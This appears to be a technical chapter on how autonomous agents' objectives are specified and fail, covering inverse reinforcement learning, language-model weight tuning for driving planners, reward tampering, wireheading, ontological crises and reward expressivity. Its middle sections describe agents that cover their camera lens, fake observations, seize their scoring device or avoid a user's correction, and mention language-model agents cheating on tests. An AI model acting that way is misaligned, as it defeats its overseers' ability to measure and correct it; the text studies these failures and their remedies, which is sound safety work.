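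Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any objective, given a suitable account of how the person turns objectives into actions. For example, a careful driver who wants to avoid pedestrians acts just like a driver who wants to hit them but always picks the worst way of doing it. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the person's objective, because reversing both the objective and the planning makes the explanation hardly any longer. Some absurd explanations, such as an objective that awards a point for whatever the person did, are simpler than the sensible one.

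The argument about simplicity is partly informal and depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language for writing the explanations, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on those details. People constantly judge each other's actions to be mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that an engineer could build in. The maximum-entropy formula already assumes that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rarer than minor ones. That assumption poorly describes a driver who habitually misjudges speed, because the formula treats a repeated mistake as a preference.

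### Fitting weights to human drivers

Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, used the formula to set the cost weights of small one-person electric vehicles. They wanted two vehicles to travel side by side so the passengers could talk. Ten pairs of people drove around an indoor course for a total of 409 minutes while talking, with cones in the way about half the time.

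The researchers drew 900 samples from these recordings. For each sample, the planner generated its candidate trajectories, and the researchers treated the one closest to the driver's actual movement over the next three seconds as the driver's choice. They computed the features from the partner's recorded movements so that errors in predicting the partner wouldn't distort the weights. The table shows how well different weights explained the choices. The last column is e raised to the mean log-likelihood, a typical probability for the chosen trajectory.

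| Weights | Mean log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | −4.774 | 0.8% |
| Equal | −3.786 | 2.3% |
| Fitted | −3.346 | 3.5% |

With equal weights, the cost function already achieves more than two thirds of the improvement over chance. That share comes from the function's terms and their preferred values, which the researchers had to settle separately. Fitting the weights improved the score further, and the gain also held for new people. When the researchers fitted the weights without each pair in turn and tested them on that pair, the score was −3.360.

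The recordings still did not fully show what the drivers wanted. The drivers were nearly always cruising, whereas the planner has to start from rest and slow down for obstacles. An objective fitted without slow states would not penalise standing still, so the researchers took a quarter of the samples from moments below 0.6 m/s. The vehicles also had a speed cap of 1.24 m/s, which hid how fast the drivers would have liked to go. Their median speeds suggested a preference of 1.09 m/s on straight stretches, but the researchers used the cap as the preferred speed instead.

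The drivers alternated between a diagonal formation, about 0.65 metres apart sideways, and a level one, about 1.41 metres apart. The cost function has only one preferred separation, so the simulated vehicles settled at about 1.16 metres. An engineer can detect the two formations by plotting the recorded distances before fitting a single preferred value.

The fit also ranks trajectories at single instants, so it can't detect problems that build up over a run, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning on the spot. The researchers therefore changed several weights by hand afterwards, so the likelihood in the table is for the fitted weights, not the adjusted ones the planner uses.

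In simulation, the planner kept the pair in a good position for conversation 61% to 92% of the time, depending on the direction and the cones. Human drivers did so 34% to 56% of the time. This difference is an error if the aim is to drive as people do, but an improvement if the aim is to let passengers talk. Morales and Ferreri chose the second aim, though which one is right can't be determined from the recordings.

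### Treating a written reward as evidence

An engineer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks the agent's behaviour in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) concludes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one in those situations, and weak evidence elsewhere. This fits the trial-and-error reward design that Knox and colleagues found.

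The method assumes that the engineer is good at writing rewards, though not perfect:

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w · f])

Here v is the written set of weights, w is the intended set, and M is the set of situations the engineer had in mind. The expectation is the intended reward that an agent following v would earn in M, and β measures the engineer's reliability. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended objective, given the written weights.

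In the paper's main example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly, expecting only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava. Because no test included lava, any weight on it would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so the written reward gives no information about the right weight.

Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps, 2 of them across lava, and a detour takes 10 steps on dirt. The agent loses 1 point per step, and the written reward adds nothing for lava. The intended reward for each step on lava could equally well be −20, 0 or +20.

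| Route | If lava is −20 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −46 | −6 | 34 | −6 | −46 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that maximises the average also crosses it, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. A robot that maximises the worst case takes the detour, but it would also do so if the unfamiliar cells held gold, a drawback that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that asking the designer about unfamiliar cases will be a better use of the uncertainty.

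The same reasoning applies at the crossing. If the engineer tested the collision penalty of 100,000 only on approaches where the detector fired, the car stopped in those tests, but it would have stopped with any penalty above 1,175. When the detector does not fire, a car with a penalty of 2,000 drives on, one with 100,000 slows, and one with a million stops. A planner that guards against the worst case therefore stops if it considers a million possible. Someone has to choose the range of penalties the planner considers, as with the range of road conditions in robust planning.

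Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because otherwise an arbitrary choice of zero for the features can change the decision. If the reference is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by comparing each option with the typical features of the training situations. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that the planner can take the worst case separately for each state or once for the whole trajectory. Taking it for each state is more cautious and proved more robust in the original experiments.

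Those experiments used a small simulated grid and simulated designers. The robot learned to avoid lava even when it received only raw sensor-like numbers and had no lava detector. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, which left no label for lava. The method assumes that the engineer's errors are random, so a mistake that engineers make consistently could lead it to infer the wrong objective.

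### Learning from corrections

A passenger who takes the wheel gives the car evidence about one specific decision. A simple learning rule compares the corrected trajectory with the planned one:

new weights = old weights + k × (corrected features − planned features),

where k sets how fast the car learns. The trouble is that one movement changes several features. If a passenger steers a metre further from a traffic cone, the car also ends up a metre further from the middle of its lane. With k = 0.5, the rule adds 0.5 to the reward for keeping away from cones and takes 0.5 off the penalty for leaving the middle of the lane, which the passenger may not have wanted.

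Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use speech to resolve this. A language model reads what the person said, picks out the relevant features, and proposes a change to each weight along with a confidence score. The weight of each feature then changes by

(s × d + m) / (L × s + 1),

where d is the feature change caused by the physical correction and m is the language model's proposal. The variance s is small when the language model is confident, and L is large for features the person didn't mention. If d = 1, m = 2 and L = 1, a confident reading (s = 0.1) changes the weight by 1.9, close to the proposal. A vague one (s = 9) changes it by 1.1, close to the physical correction. For the lane, with L = 100, m = 0 and s = 9, the change is only 0.01.

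In a simulated road scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with physical corrections alone and 0.08 with physical corrections and language combined. Language alone did about as well as the combination in simulation, where the simulated person's phrases matched the features neatly. In a study with 15 non-experts at a steering wheel, however, some gave instructions that matched none of the features, such as moving to the right lane, and the combined method had a significantly lower error than either language or physical corrections alone. One participant told the robot to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the method avoided learning the wrong preference.

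The researchers showed participants the behaviour to teach, so the study measured how well the method recovers a known objective. This is easier to score than whether it correctly infers what passengers themselves want.

### Requests that set planner weights

Several systems leave out the physical correction and use a language model to change the planner's weights directly. These systems only adjust numbers in an existing optimisation problem, although language models can also write whole problems.

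The first difficulty is understanding the request. In *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models sort commands into aggressive, normal and conservative driving. The models were right 94% of the time on average when the command named a style, but 72% of the time when it only implied one, for instance by mentioning urgency. Giving them three similar examples raised the second figure to 82%. Each style then selects a tested set of weights and limits. The styles produced clearly different lane changes in simulation, but the strongest aggressive setting took longer than the weakest (3.7 seconds against 2.5), the reverse of the expected order. The researchers have not yet tested whether drivers like the results.

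A language model can also do more than people ask. *MOMO* (2026) describes a robot that people can adapt by speech, touch or a graphical interface. The robot carried out spoken changes as intended in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of change. Its main error was adding a speed change that nobody had requested. The software rejects values outside fixed limits, and users can inspect and undo the points it adds to the robot's path.

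A language model can understand a request correctly and still choose bad weights. Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, told small language models to make a simulated model car drive less jerkily. Without hints about the controller, one model raised the typical acceleration from 1.5 to 11.8 m/s². With hints and extra training, it lowered it to 0.8. With the same hints and training, the better of the two small models improved performance by an average of 52% across four instructions. A compressed version, which the car's own computer could run faster, improved performance by 47% but did not make the driving smoother. It also took 5.5 seconds to answer, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 55 metres.

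Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, add a confirmation step. The language model sets six weights on a scale from 1 to 10 and a target speed, then describes the planned change in everyday words for the passenger to approve. In a simulated merge, the model responded to "I'm feeling dizzy" by raising the weight on acceleration and braking to 7 and leaving the weight on collision risk at 5. Relative to hard braking, collision risk then counted 29% less than it would with equal weights. The model described the change as gentler turns and no sudden changes of speed, so the passenger could approve it without learning about that trade-off. A separate, fixed penalty for trajectories with a high collision risk still applied.

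That penalty didn't prevent a collision in another test. The researchers told the language model that the car had safely joined the lane and faced no immediate risk. The resulting weights favoured fast acceleration, and the planner used them before the car had merged. Because the false description affected the decision through the objective, better sensors could not have corrected it. Weights from a cautious description avoided the crash but left the car slow afterwards. Switching between the two sets of weights at the right moment solved both problems. Engineers can test for this failure by pairing each description with scenes in which it is false.

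Language models can also improve weights that were poor to begin with. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used one to retune the weights of a driving planner. In 400 simulated scenarios, the success rate rose from 50.4% to 70.2%, and collisions fell from 19.0% to 8.4%. These results don't show whether a passenger would have chosen the new weights.

### Comparing the sources of an objective

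| Source | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Terms, measurements and exchange rates | Situations the engineer didn't foresee |
| Demonstrated | Varied recordings, suitable features and an assumption about human error | Situations absent from the recordings, and wishes the drivers couldn't act on |
| Corrected | A person who notices the problem and can intervene | The reason for the correction, and anything that never prompts one |
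| Spoken | A correct interpretation and weights with predictable effects | Exact exchange rates, and whatever the speaker takes for granted |

Demonstrations, corrections and requests all reveal little about the collision penalty, which matters most at the crossing. If every recorded driver stops after a detection, the recordings show only that the penalty is well above 1,175. A correction after a near miss can teach the car, but a correction after a crash comes too late. A passenger who asks the car to hurry is unlikely to mention pedestrians.

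The people at the kerb give no demonstrations and make no requests. Suppose the collision penalty is 2,000 and a passenger's request to hurry doubles the delay costs. After a detection, the car now slows instead of stopping, and the pedestrian's risk rises twentyfold. The hard limit of 0.001 on collision probability would prevent this, as long as the language model can't change it. Baumann and colleagues let their language model adjust the controller's constraints as well as its weights.

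## Whether the objective scores sensor readings or the world

Designers and users usually want something to happen in the world, such as a pedestrian staying unhurt or a floor getting clean. An agent can't score those events directly, so an engineer can define the reward on observations, as R(o, a), or on the states in the agent's model, as in a POMDP's R(s, a). The agent then averages the state-based reward over its belief about the current state. The reward departs from the intended objective if it is based on observations and the readings stop matching the events, or if it is based on states and the model is wrong.

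At the crossing, scoring sensor readings instead of the world can change the decision even if the car never interferes with a sensor. Suppose the engineers attach the collision cost of 100,000 to a signal from an impact sensor in the bumper. The sensor registers collisions at full speed but misses those that happen after the car has slowed or braked. After a detection, continuing still has an expected cost of 13,433. The expected cost of slowing falls from 541 to 4, and that of stopping from 37 to 10, because only the delay costs remain. The car now slows instead of stopping, which makes the pedestrian's risk twenty times as high. Only a very bad sensor would change the decision this way, since the car would still stop if the sensor registered even 2% of the slow impacts. Engineers can test the sensor by driving the car into a dummy at several speeds.

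### A cleaning robot that can cover its lens

Some agents can also change their sensor readings. Suppose a cleaning robot's camera is pointed at a dirty spot. The penalty is 3 for the time and battery used in cleaning the spot, 1 for hanging a cloth over the camera lens, and 10 for leaving dirt behind. With the lens covered, the robot's software finds no dirt in the image.

| Action | Objective over readings | Objective over states, correct model | Objective over states, no variable for the lens |
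|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cover the lens | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the objective counts dirt in the image, the robot's best action is to cover the lens. If it counts dirt in the state and the model is correct, the robot predicts that the dirt will still be there after it covers the lens, so cleaning is better. Covering is then never the best action, however unsure the robot is about the dirt, because if the probability of dirt is p, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 10p and covering has one of 1 + 10p.

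More generally, an agent with a correct model can't expect to improve its score just by choosing what to look at. Averaged over the possible readings, the belief after a reading equals the belief before it:

Σₒ P(o) b′(s | o) = b̄(s).

A clear image can lower the probability of dirt only if an image showing dirt would have raised it. A covered lens gives the same image whether or not there is dirt, so the agent's belief doesn't change.

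The last column of the table shows the results for a model whose only variable is whether there is dirt. Suppose this model treats the camera as 99% reliable and starts with a 5% chance that covering the lens removes the dirt. Covering then has an expected cost of 10.5, so the robot cleans. But if the robot tries covering once while exploring, the first clear image lowers the probability of dirt from 0.95 to 0.16, and the second lowers it to 0.002, because the model has no variable for a covered lens that could account for the clear images. A robot that learns its transition model from these beliefs will conclude that covering removes dirt, and once it gives that a probability above 0.8, covering scores better than cleaning.

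An engineer can test for both faults by covering the lens by hand and checking whether the score improves while the floor stays dirty. If it does, the robot's belief about the floor shows which fault is responsible. A robot with an objective over readings can cover its lens while correctly believing that the dirt is still there. A robot that lacks the lens variable believes the floor is clean.

### The delusion box

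Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, generalised this kind of trick to what they called a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the effect on the reward as

r = d(ř),

where ř is the reward before any interference, r is the reward the agent observes, and d depends on the state of the world. If the agent has fixed its reward sensor at 1, d returns 1 for every ř. "Wireheading" is a common name for this, after experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their own brains and forgot to eat.

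The argument that a capable agent will use the box has five premises:

1. The reward is part of the observation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent maximises its expected sum.
2. Some available action fixes the observed reward at 1.
3. The agent has explored enough to give a high probability P to the existence of such an action.
4. Doing the intended task earns an average reward r̄ below 1.
5. Using the box has no other cost to the agent.

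Using the box earns at least P per step on average. Doing the task earns at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If the task yields 0.5 on average, P has to exceed 0.67, and if it yields 0.9, P has to exceed 0.91. Without the generous assumption, the task yields r̄ whether or not there is a box, and P only has to exceed r̄. Either way, an agent that does well at its task needs to be surer of the box before using it. The cleaning robot would likewise leave its lens alone if the penalty for cleaning were less than 1.

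Ring and Orseau extend the argument to an agent that seeks certain observations and to one that tries to predict its observations correctly. Both would use the box, and the predicting agent would use it to feed itself observations that are easy to predict. An agent that seeks to learn as much as possible about its environment would not keep using the box, because it would learn nothing new from it.

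They later relax the fifth premise by letting the environment overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, a reward-maximising agent then has the same best policy as an agent that aims only to keep its program intact, because an intact program can continue to set its own reward to 1.

The agents in this argument are idealisations that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. A real policy that doesn't plan and has never tried the relevant action may never find it. The argument therefore shows that better planning makes the problem worse if an agent scores its readings, can change them and knows that it can. Designers have the most direct control over the first condition, whether the agent scores its readings.

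### Remedies and the assumptions behind them

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such incentives with diagrams in which an arrow means that one quantity can affect another. An agent has a reason to cause an event only if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's actions through the camera lens to the reward, the agent has no reason to cover the lens. If there is such a chain, the agent might have a reason to cover the lens, but does not necessarily have one.

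"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Tampering with the function means changing the program that calculates the reward or the feedback that trains that program. In a hypothetical example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS show the destination, and stops driving. In the paper's main example, an agent in a small grid is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but it can also tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling its view with pictures and then going to the goal area.

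An agent that steers using the same camera as its reward function has some reason to keep the view clear. Giving the reward function its own camera removes that reason, so a separate camera helps only if the agent can't interfere with it. Everitt and colleagues thought that agents of the time mostly couldn't tamper seriously, but they wrote before there were language-model agents that cheat on tests.

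The paper compares several remedies, most of them from earlier work.

| Remedy | What the agent maximises | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| History-based reward | A score of its full record of actions and observations | The designer's ability to recognise tampering in the record |
| Belief-based reward | A score of its belief about the state | The model, and the reward function's reading of the belief |
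| Current reward function | Future outcomes, scored by today's function | The assumption that the function depends only on states and neither affects the world nor carries information about it |
| Learning the intended reward | The reward people have in mind, inferred from their feedback | The assumed link between what people want and the feedback they give |
| Counterfactual reward function | The function people would have supplied if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | The agent's causal model of how people give feedback |

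A history-based reward could withhold credit for every clear image that follows a command to cover the lens. A suitable history-based reward exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the designer can reward exactly that policy. In the diamond example, this would mean rewarding only an agent that takes one step up, moves right and stops. But a designer who knows the right steps in that much detail could program them directly.

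Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed basing the score on the agent's model. He compares this to how, when he can't see or hear his dogs, he judges their happiness by his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. A film doesn't mislead him about them, because he knows it is make-believe. The agent infers a model from its history of actions and observations, then averages the score over the model's possible internal states. When the model is learned, the designer has to describe in advance what the score refers to and hope that the description matches something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps looking. Hibbard gives two worked examples but no general proof.

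The remedy makes the agent depend more on its model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this and argues that a bad model causes simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair point about models in general, but the cleaning robot's model can be accurate about everything that affects the image and still be wrong about the dirt.

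Everitt and colleagues explain how a learned model could end up like that. Training a model to predict observations rewards it for tracking the dirt only if some later observation might reveal it. In the diamond example, the pictures can come off again, so remembering where the real diamonds are improves the model's predictions. If the cloth never comes off the robot's lens, the dirt doesn't affect any future image, and training doesn't reward the model for representing it. Engineers can change this by uncovering the lens at random times during training.

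Scoring the future by today's reward function addresses the other kind of tampering, where the agent rewrites the function itself. But it can also make the agent avoid correction, depending on how the agent predicts its own later behaviour. In another version of the grid, the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. An agent that expects to act on the corrected function avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if it would always act on today's function doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. The advantage of the first design is that it protects the function from accidents.

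An agent that learns the intended reward goes to the user as soon as possible, because the user's correction is informative. But the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from data how feedback relates to it, and the designer has to specify that link. Armstrong and Mindermann described the same difficulty for irrational drivers. Seeking information can also cause harm, for example if the agent interrogates the user by force.

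These remedies address only the agent's reasons for tampering. Someone still has to specify a good reward.

### When better state variables replace the old ones

An advantage of defining an objective over observations rather than states is that it keeps its meaning when the agent's model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model without atoms replaces the old one, the objective refers to something the new model doesn't contain, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. An objective over sensor inputs avoids this problem, but he rejects that solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

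His alternative is to translate the objective. A function φ gives, for each state in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The value of a new state s₁ is then

U₁(s₁) = Σ φ(s₀ | s₁) U₀(s₀), summed over the old states s₀.

A program searches for two translations between the models, φ and one in the opposite direction, that let each model best reproduce the other's transitions and sensor readings.

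De Blanc tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right and sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten searches, φ matched the two ends to the old ends and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. As desired, the right end kept its value of 1 and the other cells got 0.

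Other goals translate less cleanly. If the goal had been the third of the four cells, the same φ would give a value of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 to the third, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is reasonable if the designer meant "next to the right end" but wrong if the designer meant "two steps from the left end", and the old objective doesn't specify which. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

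Matching states by their predictions can also carry an old mistake into a better model. Suppose the cleaning robot's engineers add the missing lens variable. The new state "dirt present, lens covered" predicts a clear image, and the only old state that predicts a clear image is "no dirt". A translation that matches readings therefore gives the new state a dirt penalty of 0, so the robot still covers its lens even though its model now represents the dirt correctly.

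Ordinary retraining can have a similar effect. Everitt and colleagues point out that one model might encode 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes those numbers directly as input would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. Developers can check for this by keeping a fixed set of recorded situations that people have ranked and testing after every model update whether the objective still ranks them the same way.

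According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so new physics doesn't change what people value. An objective defined on dirty floors would probably still work if the agent learned a better theory of atoms, but it might not if the agent learned a better theory of what counts as dirt.

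### The line between agent and environment

A POMDP treats the agent as outside its environment, connected to it by a fixed set of actions and a fixed observation model. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a man called Alexei playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, sees it only on the screen, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. They contrast him with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Any physical robot is in Emmy's situation, which differs from Alexei's in four ways.

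- She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs. The robot's lens is an object in the room, and so is the cloth.
- She is smaller than her environment, so no model she can hold is exactly right. The guarantee that choosing what to look at can't improve the expected score held only for a correct model.
- She can think about herself and improve herself, so she may change her own objective.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything else, and other things can damage or alter them.

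Adding a variable for the lens fixes one failure, but the robot could also face the wall, smear the lens or pull out a cable. An engineer can list such cases but can't know that the list is complete.

The boundary also matters for the basic rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. The rule needs a predicted outcome for every action, including those the agent won't take. If the agent is part of its own model and is certain it will stop, the probability of continuing is 0, and the probability of a collision given that it continues is

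P(collision and continue) / P(continue) = 0 / 0.

Planners like the one at the crossing avoid this by treating the action as a free input, which works as long as nothing else in the model predicts what the planner will choose. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents reasoning by formal proof that take $5 instead of $10 because they have proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing, a proof that is valid only because they don't take the $10.

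An agent that maximises the output of a scoring device has a reason to seize the device. One proposed remedy is for the agent to evaluate the predicted outcomes of its plans with the scoring function itself before acting. The function would then score the plan to seize the device, presumably badly. This removes the direct incentive to tamper, but the designer still has to say what the function should score. If it scores how well people's wishes are satisfied, the agent could change the wishes, for instance with a drug that makes people want only the drug.

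*Embedded Agency* also discusses getting feedback about a situation from outside that situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback on a covered lens comes through that same lens, so covering it can look like a good choice. If a resident inspects the floor the next day, the robot can learn that evenings with a covered lens went badly. The robot must be unable to tamper with the inspection, or the same problem applies there. *Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of open problems and doesn't estimate how often they arise in practice. A car at a crossing with a few fixed actions is much closer to Alexei, who is separate from his environment, than to Emmy, who is part of hers. This isn't true of an agent that can edit its own files.

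### Which goals a reward function can express

Everything so far has assumed that some reward, on readings or states, would express the intended objective if the designer could find it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis makes this general: all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when it holds. They start from a person's preferences between probability distributions over histories, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity, which also underlie the rule of maximum expected utility. The others are:

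- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a gamble that includes A is better than the same gamble with B in its place.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

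Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity together give every history h a value u(h), and the empty history can have the value 0. Let r(t) be the value of the single step t. Comparing h with the empty history, the last condition gives u(t followed by h) − r(t) = γ(t) × u(h), and so

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

This is a sum of rewards with a discount factor that can vary from step to step. Without the last condition, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history.

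Under the theorem, the reward is a function of whatever the preferences concern, which can be the agent's own observations and actions or what a designer observes. If the designer can see the true states of a POMDP, the reward is a function of states and actions. A homeowner's preference for clean floors can therefore have a valid reward function that the robot can't calculate from its camera. Either someone who can see the floor has to supply the reward, or the robot has to estimate it with a model.

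A limit on average risk breaks independence. Suppose the goal at the crossing is to minimise delay while keeping the average collision probability at or below 0.001. In the table's first case, every approach is like the one after a detection. In the second, only one approach in ten is, and the other nine have no risk and no delay.

| Policy after a detection | Average delay cost | Average collision probability | Within the limit |
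|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, every approach | 10 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| Slow, every approach | 4 | 0.0054 | No |
| Stop, one approach in ten | 1 | 0.00003 | Yes |
| Slow, one approach in ten | 0.4 | 0.0005 | Yes |

Stopping is better in the first case and slowing is better in the second, even though the other nine approaches are the same under both policies. No fixed reward can produce that reversal, because mixing each option with the same nine approaches shrinks the difference between their scores but does not change which score is higher. Strictly ranked rules violate continuity, because if any increase in a pedestrian's risk is worse than any delay, no gamble that includes the extra risk is exactly as good as a long but safe wait.

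Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that when a designer has several rewards and a rule for combining them, a single reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes rules that rank the rewards in strict priority, set limits on them, or maximise the lowest one. They also show that a single reward usually can't express goals about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

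These results depend on what it means to express a goal. A suitable reward always exists if it only has to make one policy optimal and that policy picks a fixed action in each state. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. The driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked fail this stricter test.

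Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can capture. One has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and should use the wet mop in one and the dry mop in the other, but it doesn't matter which room gets which. A policy's total is the score for its mop in room 1 plus the score for its mop in room 2.

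| Mop in room 1 | Mop in room 2 | Total | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Dry | W₁ + D₂ | Yes |
| Dry | Wet | D₁ + W₂ | Yes |
| Wet | Wet | W₁ + W₂ | No |
| Dry | Dry | D₁ + D₂ | No |

The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward for a given task and environment or establish that none exists.

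The robot's problem disappears if the state includes the mop it used last, because the reward can then give points for switching. Adding information to the state also works for some attitudes to risk. Suppose a designer prefers a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and so wants to maximise the expected square root of the total. If the state includes the running total, each step can earn √(new total) − √(old total), and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

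Extra memory doesn't let a reward express the limit on average risk, because the average runs over many possible approaches and no single history contains it. A designer who wants such a limit has to keep it separate from the reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several separate rewards can together specify any set of acceptable deterministic policies, except in degenerate cases. For the mopping robot, one score could count wet mopping and another dry mopping, with a minimum for each. According to Bowling and colleagues, gaining this expressive power means violating at least one of the five conditions.

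## Carrying out the action and testing the objective in the closed loop

The action a planner chooses may not be carried out exactly. In a car, a tracking controller turns the planned trajectory into commands for the steering, engine and brakes, which respond with a delay and within physical limits. The sensors then record where the car went, and this becomes the next observation. An objective can score either the planned motion or the resulting motion, and improving one score doesn't always improve the other.

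### Delay, limits and the tracking controller

If L seconds pass between sensing and acting, a car at speed v travels vL metres before its command takes effect. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, add this to the braking distance at deceleration a, so the car needs

v²/(2a) + vL

metres to stop. At 10 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2 metres. The planner on the dry road started braking 7.2 metres before the stop line and expected to stop with 0.1 metres to spare. If its model leaves out the delay, the brakes take hold 5.2 metres before the line and the car crosses it at 5.2 m/s. A plot of the measured deceleration separates this fault from the wet road. Late brakes reach the full 7 m/s² after a pause, whereas on the wet road the deceleration never exceeds 4.

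Computation may be a small part of the delay. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a small model car whose software records the time at every stage, from the camera to the motors. The median delay was 59.5 milliseconds, of which the neural network took 2.5. Most of the rest came from reading out the sensor and sending the image over Wi-Fi. In full-size cars, the machinery alone can take longer than that total. Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting in the Future*, measured average delays of 140 milliseconds for the steering and 280 for the engine torque of a Mercedes-AMG sports car.

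A tracking controller compares the car's position with the requested path and steers to close the gap. With a delay, it corrects an error that has since changed, so the car overshoots and may start to swing from side to side. According to *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control* (2025), delay degrades tracking more when the controller is tuned to return to the path faster. When Werner and colleagues simulated a drifting car, the swings became catastrophic at delays above 95 milliseconds. They fixed this by running a model of the car 170 milliseconds forward, including the commands already sent but not yet carried out, and giving the controller the predicted state. This is the prediction step of the Bayes filter again, applied up to the moment when the action takes effect.

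The tyres may also be unable to produce the forces the controller commands. The drift controller then prioritises the car's angle to its direction of travel over its path, because losing the angle would make the car spin. This is a ranking of outcomes, like the ranked rules for pedestrians and following vans, but it is in the controller, so someone reviewing the planner's objective wouldn't see it.

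*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that adjusts a planner's output before the car carries it out. The layer raised an existing planner's driving score by 13.6 points and cut collisions from 117 to 97 without retraining. It has its own term for progress. On a subset of 36 routes, removing that term cut collisions from 10 to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22. Choosing the term's weight therefore means choosing how to trade collisions against completed routes.

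Many simulators pause the traffic while the planner computes, which hides the planner's delay. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a driving system this way, then tested it again with the traffic moving until each command took effect.

| Delay | Distance travelled at 10 m/s | Driving score | Routes driven successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 80.3 | 56% |
| 0.1 s | 1 m | 75.6 | 52% |
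| 0.5 s | 5 m | 50.2 | 17% |
| 1 s | 10 m | 11.3 | 1% |

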